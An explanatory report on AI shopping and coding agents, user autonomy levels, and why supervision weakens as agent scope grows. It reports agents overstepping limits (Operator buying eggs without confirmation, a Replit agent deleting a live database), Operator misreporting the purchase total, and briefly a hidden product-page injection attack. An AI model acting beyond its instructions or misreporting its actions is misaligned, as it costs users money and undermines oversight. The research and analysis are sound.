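# The scope of AI agents' autonomy and the gap between what users want and what agents do

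## What it means to let an AI agent act and buy for you

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, whereas a chatbot only gives answers. The agent may fill in forms, send messages, edit files or pay for goods. In delegated purchasing, the user sets the task and an agent makes some or all of the choices, such as the product, seller, price and delivery speed. AI companies and retailers brought these agents to ordinary consumers in 2025 and 2026. Their appeal is that users don't have to watch each step, so they may learn of a purchase only after the agent has paid for it.

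In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried out Operator, an agent that OpenAI then offered as a preview to its highest-paying subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the software reads a web browser through screenshots, works it with the same mouse and keyboard actions a person would use, and hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Fowler recounts that he told the agent to find "the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" available for delivery to his address and gave it the logins it needed for grocery delivery services. It found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved its search to the delivery service Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his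 credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs at $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Delivery cost $7.99, service fees $4, a priority fee $3, the tip $3 and the bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported the purchase in its own window afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

The safeguard that failed was confirmation, which requires the agent to stop until the user approves a stated action. OpenAI's rule was that Operator should ask for confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including purchases, but Fowler received no request. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case was not the only one. The company also promised better detection of ambiguous situations,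 but Fowler's request was not especially ambiguous. He asked for a search, and the agent also made a purchase.

### Advising and acting

In the same week, Fowler asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he doubted the figure and checked the browser window. Operator had missed a minus sign, and the plan cost $13 less than his current one. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and added that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. Misreading the plan's price was arguably the larger of the two errors, but it cost Fowler nothing because he still had to decide whether to switch.

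A system that advises leaves the user to decide whether to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on how people work with AI long assumed a person would judge each thing the system retrieved, recommended or generated before anything happened in the world. With an agent, a mistake may take effect before anyone has judged it. Among the paper's examples is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent two hours in 2023 declaring its love for a journalist, who could have closed the window at any time. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database, and the founder found out afterwards.

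The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly as a software system that includes at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions there. This definition is useful because it doesn't require independence, and an agent that asks before every step can still spend money. Lassiter and Bent also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would take it.

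### The parties to a purchase

A shopping agent is an AI agent that finds, chooses or pays for goods and services for a user. At least five parties are involved when it buys something. The user sets the task, and the provider is the company that offers the agent. The merchant sells the goods. The issuer is the bank or company that provided the user's payment card. A payment network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries payment messages between the merchant's bank and the issuer and sets rules for both. In the egg purchase, Fowler was the user, OpenAI the provider and Instacart the merchant. The card app, which is on the payment side, alerted him.

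These roles can overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, which sends a customer's payment and address details to other merchants. Amazon is then both a retailer and the provider of an agent that shops elsewhere. Providers may also have a stake in the sale. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that Meta offers its Muse agent for free and hopes that transaction fees on the agent's purchases will offset the cost of running it.

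When an agent buys something, the merchant sees an order and a valid means of payment, the issuer sees an amount and the merchant's name, and the provider may have a log of the agent's steps, but only the user knows what they wanted. A merchant looking at Fowler's order would have had no obvious way to tell that the customer wanted only to find a price.

Agents also differ in how they buy from a store. Some check out through a commerce protocol, in which the store gives them direct access to its checkout, while others use the store's ordinary pages as a shopper would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, reports that orders through ordinary pages rose from 15% of agent orders in early September to 80% in the week of November 23, 2026. Forter first detected Muse, an agent that buys through ordinary pages, two weeks after the September figure.

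### Scope and autonomy

Scope is the range of actions, resources and choices available to an agent in a task. Autonomy is how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved. The two can increase together or separately.

Feng and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, using "agency" for an agent's capacity to form and carry out an intention, which is limited by its tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has very little agency, yet it may run large volumes of calculations in the background all day without supervision. Another agent may have many tools and still ask the user for feedback before it continues. In shopping, an agent that can only reorder one brand of coffee filters from one store might run for a year without its owner looking, while an agent with access to every saved card, an email account and the open web might have to ask before each click. The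 filter agent can at worst buy too many filters, whereas the other could do serious damage if the user approved a harmful step or the requirement to ask failed.

Fowler never explicitly set a scope for Operator. He logged it in to grocery services so that it could search them, which was all the task required, but the logins also let it pay with the cards he had saved there. He writes that he did not think about this at the time.

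Autonomy is harder to define, because researchers measure it in different ways. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement. Developers decide this separately from the agent's capability, so a very capable model may still have to consult its user before every action. Wang and colleagues also hold that deployment, and not the model alone, determines how much an agent does between contacts with people. But they coded 695 documented incidents according to the role people actually held at the moment of failure.

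The two approaches would usually give the same answer, but they differ in the egg case. Feng and colleagues place Operator at the second of their five levels, among agents that stay in close and frequent contact with the user. OpenAI meant it to stop before buying, but it went from a search to a paid order without any contact with the user. A provider can describe an agent's design in advance, which is useful, but what the agent did between contacts is a better measure of how far it strayed from what its user wanted.

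### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues build their five levels on the role that remains for the user. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same throughout and vary only the user's involvement. The table does likewise with one purchase, a vacuum cleaner. (The role of "operator" has no connection with OpenAI's product.)

| Level and role | How user and agent divide the work | Buying a vacuum cleaner |
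|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user browses the stores and has the agent summarise reviews of a model on the screen |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent compares prices while the user reads reviews, then the user takes over the browser to pay |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's preferences and feedback | The agent asks about pets, carpets and budget, and redoes its shortlist when the user objects to a brand |
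| 4. Approver | The agent decides, and turns to the user only when it meets a blocker or needs consent to a consequential action | The agent picks a model and a seller, fills the cart and asks the user to approve the order |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read a log and switch it off | The agent chooses, pays and arranges delivery, and the user sees the order in the log |

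The roles of consultant and approver are easy to confuse because the user hears from the agent in both. The agent asks a consultant open questions, such as what matters to them in a vacuum cleaner, but asks an approver to accept or refuse a choice it has already made. An approver who would have preferred a quieter vacuum may never learn that the agent passed one over.

An observer cannot steer the agent and has only an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound over many steps. They see a possible case for this top level of autonomy where a user's intervention would make the result worse. They also see one where the agent works in a closed setting such as a simulation, but that would exclude shopping with a real card.

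### Approval at checkout and purchases made while the user is away

When a purchase goes wrong, it matters a great deal whether the user approved the order before the agent paid. A user who approves at checkout has a chance to see the item, the seller and the total first, even if the agent has searched for hours. An agent that buys while the user is away, such as one with a standing instruction to reorder printer toner, relies on consent the user gave before knowing the product, the seller or the final price.

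The level of autonomy does not always determine which of these will happen. At the approver level described by Feng and colleagues, the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. If the user leaves payment off that list, the agent pays without asking. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent may struggle to tell reliably which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

Providers have mostly kept some check in place. The Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. It says many platforms still do not operate fully independently, partly because American law on electronic transactions gives providers a reason to let users catch errors. Newer products make it easier to buy without a prompt each time. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets agents pay within limits that the user sets, and some payment systems store such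 limits in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allowed.

In a way, the egg purchase belongs to both categories. OpenAI intended users to approve purchases at checkout, but Operator placed this order without confirmation, which made it an unattended one. A working confirmation would have shown Fowler that Operator was about to buy something, which he had not asked for, but it might not have shown him the correct price. If the prompt had used Operator's own total, he would have seen $19.68, almost $12 less than he paid.

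### How many people let agents buy

By late 2026, many people had used AI to help choose purchases, but very few had let it place the order. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. PYMNTS's *Consumers Use AI Assistants but Hesitate to Hand Over Their Wallets* attributes the 23% figure to research by Visa. The same research found that 61% of consumers would trust Visa itself with such transactions, a result in which Visa has an obvious interest.

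Shoppers were more cautious still over the Black Friday weekend. Ndidi Oteh, who heads the marketing and design firm Accenture Song, put agents' share of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday at under 1% and thought it could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a much lower figure of about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Landymore reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the weekend. That would be about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same period a year earlier. These figures cover different sets of purchases, and Stripe's measures dollars while Manic's measures orders. Agents also place larger orders, averaging $218 on Forter's network this season compared with $98 for direct purchases,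 which could explain some of the difference.

Agent orders have grown very fast from this small base. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season. Muse, which Meta introduced only in September 2026, placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29, followed by xAI's Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. AI also brings shoppers to stores without buying for them. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) cites Adobe's measurement of a 91% rise in AI-generated traffic to American retail sites over the year.

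Forter counts an order as an agent order only if the agent itself placed it, which leaves out shoppers who click through from an AI assistant and sales that AI merely influenced. But it does not separate orders that a user approved at the last step from orders that an agent completed while the user was away, and neither does Stripe's $20 million total. Unattended purchases are therefore an unknown part of agents' share, which was well under 1%.

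## Wants, instructions, permissions and actions

In a delegated purchase, the user's wants, the instruction, the permission and the action can differ from one another. The user's wants are all the outcomes they would accept if they saw them before payment. The instruction is what the user told the agent, in words or settings. The permission is what the system technically lets the agent do, such as spend up to a limit, and the action is what the agent does. The gap is the difference between what the user wants and what the agent does.

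In the egg purchase, Fowler's instruction matched his wishes fairly well, but his saved cards gave the agent much wider permission, and the agent went beyond the instruction. Other unwanted purchases are harder to judge because the user's instruction arguably covers them.

### The usual printer toner

A person at home tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner, which costs $62, and has set a limit of $150. The agent buys a substitute from a new seller for $88 and pays $34 for overnight delivery, $122 in all. The law firm FBT Gibbons uses a similar example, charged to a corporate card, in *The Authority Problem*, an article about what users authorise AI agents to do when buying things for them. The prices here are invented.

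The total is almost twice the usual price but $28 under the limit. The order stays within every recorded limit, so if the user would have refused it when asked, it is a permitted but unwanted purchase.

FBT Gibbons lists several readings of "usual", including the last item bought, the item bought most often and the preferred brand. If a user has ordered the same cartridge six times in a row, all of these readings refer to that cartridge, and none includes an $88 substitute. But the instruction doesn't cover what the agent should do if that cartridge is out of stock. The user might want anything that fits the printer, prefer to wait, or want the agent to ask.

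Whether a substitute is acceptable probably depends on what the user prints. Someone who prints documents for clients may care much more about the brand than someone who prints shopping lists. "Reorder" suggests the same seller as before, and a user may have reasons for staying with a store, such as easy returns. The instruction doesn't specify delivery speed. Paying $34 for overnight delivery makes sense if the printer is empty and a form is due tomorrow, but it wastes money if the user has a spare cartridge.

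The user could also accept each change separately but reject the whole order. They might accept an $88 substitute with free delivery, or pay extra for fast delivery of the $62 cartridge, and still object to paying for both the substitute and fast delivery. People judge a purchase as a whole, whereas settings usually check one feature at a time.

### What is lost at each step

The gap between what a user wants and what an agent does first opens when the user writes the instruction. Users leave details out of a request like "Reorder the usual toner" because they expect the agent to understand them. People also often don't know their own requirements in detail until they see a result that fails to meet them. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used an AI research agent. They examined 203 cases in which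 the person rewrote a request after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first requests, 45% lacked a boundary such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample leaves out requests that nobody rewrote, so it can't be used to estimate how often people omit something important.

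More is lost when the instruction becomes a permission, because software can enforce only conditions that it can check. It can compare a price with a ceiling or a seller with a list, but it has no simple check for "a sensible replacement". A limit's meaning may also change. The user may have set $150 to prevent a disaster, but the system allows every order up to that amount. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a $500 allowance for office supplies, which leaves open whether the agent may change brands, add a subscription or pay for faster shipping. The firm also distinguishes permission from authority, which is what the law treats the user as having empowered the agent to do.

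The agent must then choose one order from those the system permits. FBT Gibbons traces many unwanted results to ordinary product features at this stage. A ranking formula may put the fastest seller above the cheapest. A substitution rule may treat two cartridges as equivalent when the user would not. The software may also infer from one past choice of express shipping that the user is in a hurry, which could explain the $34 in the toner order. All of these features are reasonable, and a provider that reviewed the order would find that its system had worked as designed.

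Despite the losses, an agent that guesses well may buy exactly what the user wanted, even with a poor instruction and a very loose limit.

### A model of permitted and wanted offers

Invented numbers can illustrate how limits affect the gap. Suppose that 40 offers of toner fall within the user's limits and that the user would accept 12 of them. The other 28 are permitted but unwanted, including the $122 order. The limits also block 3 offers that the user would have accepted, such as a three-pack for $165, which works out at $55 a cartridge.

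Now suppose the user also bans new sellers. Only 20 offers remain, of which the user would accept 10.

| | Original limits | Original limits and no new sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted offers | 40 | 20 |
| Permitted and acceptable | 12 | 10 |
| Permitted but unwanted | 28 | 10 |
| Acceptable but blocked | 3 | 5 |

The ban removes 18 unwanted offers but also 2 acceptable ones, perhaps including the usual cartridge for $58 at a store the user has never tried. This seems worthwhile, but half of the remaining offers are still unwanted. The user could block almost all of these by allowing only the exact cartridge, from one store, for up to $65 with standard delivery. However, the user would then be left without toner if the price rose by $4, and the agent would be doing little more than a subscription does.

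How strict to be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Blocking a purchase the user wanted delays it and takes up some of their time. An unwanted purchase may mean only a trip to the post office if the seller accepts returns, but the user could lose hundreds of dollars if the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

The counts measure the room for error, not how often errors happen. An agent that picked at random would make an unwanted purchase 70% of the time under the original limits and 50% of the time after the ban. An agent that knew the user's wishes perfectly would always pick one of the 12 acceptable offers, so the ban's only effect would be to remove some of those offers. The value of a limit therefore depends on how well the agent works out what the user left unsaid.

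### Other ways a purchase can go wrong

Complaints about an agent's purchase can have little to do with an incomplete instruction. In a fraud, someone the user never authorized places the order, for example with a stolen login. In a malfunction, the software doesn't work as designed, as when an agent spends $160 despite a $150 limit. A product may also be faulty even though the agent chose well, as when the usual cartridge arrives leaking.

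Manipulation by a third party is a separate problem. A seller might hide text on a product page that tells AI agents to choose its cartridge, and the agent might obey. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates such attacks from the risks of missing information, which arise in harmless tasks where nobody is trying to deceive the agent.

These problems can overlap with the gap. Operator's failure to ask Fowler for confirmation was a malfunction that led to an unwanted purchase. The toner order, however, could happen even if every component worked as intended and every seller was honest.

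A change of mind is the hardest case to distinguish from a gap between what the user wanted and what the agent did. Suppose the user would have approved the $122 order on Monday but regrets it on Wednesday after finding a spare cartridge. The agent did what the user wanted at the time, so there was no gap, but the complaint may sound the same. *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, places a "misauthorized" group between fraud and purchases that the user plainly authorised but regrets. A misauthorized purchase is one that a genuine agent made within its settings but outside the user's real expectations. The firm expects the parties to argue about which group a purchase belongs to. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the law firm Goodwin, a consumer who simply dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to present this as a failure of acceptance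 or delivery.

Users form some preferences only when someone asks about them. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's own question may prompt a user to reconsider or to notice a new preference. For example, a toner buyer who had never thought about delivery might refuse to pay $34 for fast delivery if the agent asked. If the agent bought it without asking, the purchase would count as unwanted under the test of whether the user would have refused if asked. This seems right, since the user never chose fast delivery, but it means the size of the gap can depend partly on how the agent would have worded the question.

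### A flight that meets every stated criterion

Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight meeting all the user's specifications. The passenger has only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags.

The passenger gave the agent the task, so this is not fraud, and nobody tampered with the agent. The flights are hard to call faulty, because the airline may run both as sold. The passenger did not change their mind either, since they wanted to reach their destination all along. Malfunction is harder to rule out. If the provider promised an agent that checks whether connections are practical, the agent malfunctioned. If it promised only to match the user's criteria, the software worked, and the booking is an example of the gap between what the user wanted and what the agent did. Goodwin suggests that the user could dispute the booking on the ground that a ticket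 usable in the real world was an implicit condition.

Nearly every traveller with checked bags would refuse the flight, and a competent human travel agent would notice the problem without knowing anything about the passenger. But plenty of people would be happy with the $122 toner order, so an assistant would have to know something about this particular user to see that it was wrong.

The user could require connections of at least two hours. That would exclude this flight but not an itinerary that arrives at one airport and departs from another across the city.

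### Why no instruction covers every case

In economics, a complete contingent contract specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review several decades of research in which economists and legal scholars conclude that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. Their example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It leaves out that the parties don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

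Contracts have gaps partly because people can't foresee everything. They may also decide that working out and drafting more terms isn't worth the effort. Some conditions can't be described clearly, or can't be verified at a reasonable cost in a dispute. People also leave some terms open on purpose because they expect to know more later, when they can renegotiate or have a third party such as a court decide.

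The toner buyer is in much the same position. They probably did not think about what the agent should do if the cartridge was out of stock, and writing rules for every possibility would take longer than buying the toner themselves. "A seller I would trust" is hard to express as a setting. They may also have assumed that the agent would check with them if anything unusual happened, which is a kind of planned renegotiation.

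A reward function gives an AI system a score for how good each outcome is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe errors in these functions as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their reasons also apply well to a shopper's instructions, although the shopper can correct an instruction in seconds if the agent gives them the chance.

Incomplete contracts between people work because people fill the gaps with shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an earlier example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function contains nothing about vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase. Her contract contains nothing about vases either, but law and custom add implied terms. She can predict that people would blame her for breaking the vase,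 and she has reasons to care, since she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

The worker can usually tell whether breaking the vase matters, and can ask someone when she can't. A fixed rule against breaking things would not give the robot the same ability. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery.

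The argument that AI agents cannot rely on shared norms thus concerns both knowledge and motive. An agent would have to predict which actions people would object to and give those predictions weight when it chooses. It doesn't lose its job or its reputation among friends for a bad purchase, so its designers have to supply a substitute for these pressures. Goodwin expects the lack of human judgment to cause trouble and warns that an agent may fill a gap in a way that isn't reasonable from the point of view of human experience.

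### How well newer models fill the gaps

AI models know far more about what people expect than they did in 2018. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), language models predicted norms more accurately than nearly all individual people. Results across cultures are weaker. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations. It reports that models make societies look more alike than they are. An agent could therefore fill a gap in its instructions with a norm that its user's community doesn't share.

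An agent should be able to reject the one-hour connection from knowledge of norms alone. That knowledge helps less with the toner, because no norm determines whether this user would pay $34 to have a cartridge tomorrow. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms and learning a person's preferences as separate research programmes.

Developers also decide how much a model should infer beyond the user's words. In a guide to its Claude 4 models, Anthropic says it trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, and that users who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of older models may have to ask for it. A literal agent is less likely to add overnight delivery to an order, but it may also be less likely to notice that a flight is useless. Anthropic tells users of its coding tool that Claude "can infer intent, but it can't read your mind", so it advises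 them to mention their constraints.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), the test closest to real shopping, partly supports the reply. It tested seven models on 662 tasks based on real Amazon products. Each shopper's requirements were partly in the request, partly in a profile and partly available only if the agent asked the right question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 57.1% of tasks. The models' average accuracy was 51.8% when the request hinted at one requirement or none, but 27.2% when it hinted at three or more. Adding explicitly stated requirements did not have this effect, which suggests that the models struggled with the hints rather than with the number of requirements.

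Nearly all the models looked at the shopper's profile, but they often failed to use it. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request but only 69.8% of those in the profile. Asking questions more often did not guarantee that a model would learn what the shopper wanted and act on it. GPT-5.4 asked the shopper a question in every task, but it was less accurate overall than Opus 4.6, which was among the models that asked in only 10–20% of tasks.

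Zhang and colleagues found that asking users questions helped agents much more in retail customer service than in shopping. Their simulated users had limited patience and could change their minds without saying so. In the shopping test, an agent that never asked succeeded 52.5% of the time, and the best agent that could ask reached 58.0%. In retail customer service, asking raised success from 49.9% to as much as 71.6%. Many of the shopping successes came from good guesses. With one simple method of asking, the agent succeeded in 54.8% of all tasks, and in 31.4% of all tasks it succeeded without fully drawing out the user's hidden wishes. The researchers also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which their two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user intended and what they had communicated, although a mismatch doesn't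 always lead to a wrong result.

Agents can also miss information that is available to them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earbuds to listen to a podcast. A good agent notices that each listener would hear only one stereo channel and switches the phone to mono. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of tasks. This figure probably understates everyday performance, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and did not let agents ask questions. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, more than its successors GPT-5.1 (20.5%) and GPT-5.2 (33.7%). Agents commonly failed by acting without first checking available information, such as the user's calendar.

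More capable models will presumably be better at finding such clues, and stronger ones have appeared since most of these tests. But capability helps only when there is a clue to find. If the user's spare cartridge is in a drawer and not in any record, the agent cannot infer that overnight delivery is pointless. It has to ask or default to the cheaper option.

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the information is missing. They removed different parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting access rights for a folder. They then ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 models, more than 20,000 times in total. With full instructions, agents finished the task and respected its restrictions in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left out the goal, agents finished the task in only 13.8% of runs. When they left out the restrictions, agents finished the task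 in 77.5% of runs and respected the unstated restrictions in 4.7%, but never did both in the same run.

Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience. Users will notice when an agent lacks a clear goal, because it tends to leave the work unfinished, but they may not notice when it lacks a necessary restriction, because it finishes and delivers something that looks fine. The agents rarely asked about restrictions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success from zero to only 3.2%. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed details from research questions. The agents filled the gaps with assumptions from their training, and their reports met fewer of the user's needs, but the citations remained about as accurate as before.

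Agents ask more often when they can't tell which object the user means, but many still guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents, mostly running on smaller models, routine maintenance jobs with confirmation switched off. When the instruction named the exact object, the agent did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, the share fell to 8.6%. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake could spread and be irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

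Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact object, which they consider the easiest precaution a user can take. Like "the old one", "the usual toner" doesn't name an exact object, although an order history may make its meaning clear. A model number would identify the cartridge, but the agent would still have to decide what to do if it was out of stock.

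## Why supervision weakens as scope grows

A user whose instruction leaves something out can still prevent an unwanted purchase by watching the agent and correcting it. How well this works depends on how much there is to watch. The argument that supervision weakens as scope grows has five premises:

1. An agent with wider scope makes more choices that matter to the user.
2. The user's attention doesn't grow to match.
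3. Repeated requests produce habitual approval, which means that users approve without reading because nearly all earlier requests were harmless.
4. The agent holds the information needed to judge its choices.
5. Some actions take effect before anyone can review them.

If these premises are all true, a user who widens an agent's scope will miss more of its departures from what they wanted and notice others too late. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and most of it comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

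### More choices for each instruction

Wider scope adds choices almost by definition, but it's less obvious how many of them the user would care about.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about 16 in sessions where the agent made most of the planning decisions.

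A programmer may be happy to leave execution to the agent, since working code matters more than which files it changed. Shoppers care a great deal about execution. When the whole plan is "Reorder the toner", execution includes choosing the product, seller and price. An agent that restocked 33 household items a month and chose a product, seller and delivery option for each would make 99 such choices.

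Most actions are harmless, however. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email) made through the company's public interface for developers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 actions would include about one irreversible action, which a user could easily check if they knew which one it was. But users can object to reversible actions too. A user might be able to return the $88 cartridge and still be annoyed that the agent bought it.

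People may also be giving agents bigger jobs as the agents improve. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. Complaints about agents not following instructions or agreed plans fell from about 31% to 21% of the total, while complaints about agents wasting resources, running on without progress or stopping too early made up a growing share. The paper suggests that users may have responded to better instruction-following by delegating larger and more complex tasks.

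### Attention does not keep up

People are less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. In Anthropic's usage study, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more independence. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

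Even users who are involved may not check the right things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the supplied tests. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

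Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it could not have revealed the problem. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. Participants were also overconfident. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

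Participants spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). A shopper who checked every choice thoroughly enough to catch such defects would save little time by using an agent.

Attention can recover, at least briefly, after an agent visibly fails. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These groups are very small, and the 11 cases come from six people. The evidence that feedback helps is firmer. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Some of this improvement may come from practice, but it suggests that people can learn to supervise better when they find out what they missed. Shoppers often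 never find out, since the toner buyer, for example, would see a charge of $122 but probably not the cheaper offers the agent passed over.

### Habitual approval

Security researchers knew about habitual approval long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work from 2012 showing that few users pay attention to or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app. It also cites a 2010 finding that people more or less automatically accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate.

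The largest body of data on agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a particular action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

Users are willing to object when an agent asks about the direction of the work, but they object much less when it asks about one command among dozens. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. The rejected plans don't prove it either, because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different approach.

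Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which screens each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that testers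 had approved and missed only 6 that testers caught.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat.

These results warrant some caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The results also cover only coding, where a request may show a technical command that takes effort to understand.

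Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. The company did not assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, manual approval evidently fails to stop some serious mistakes outside the test environment too.

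*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) independently found a similar but less dramatic pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments.

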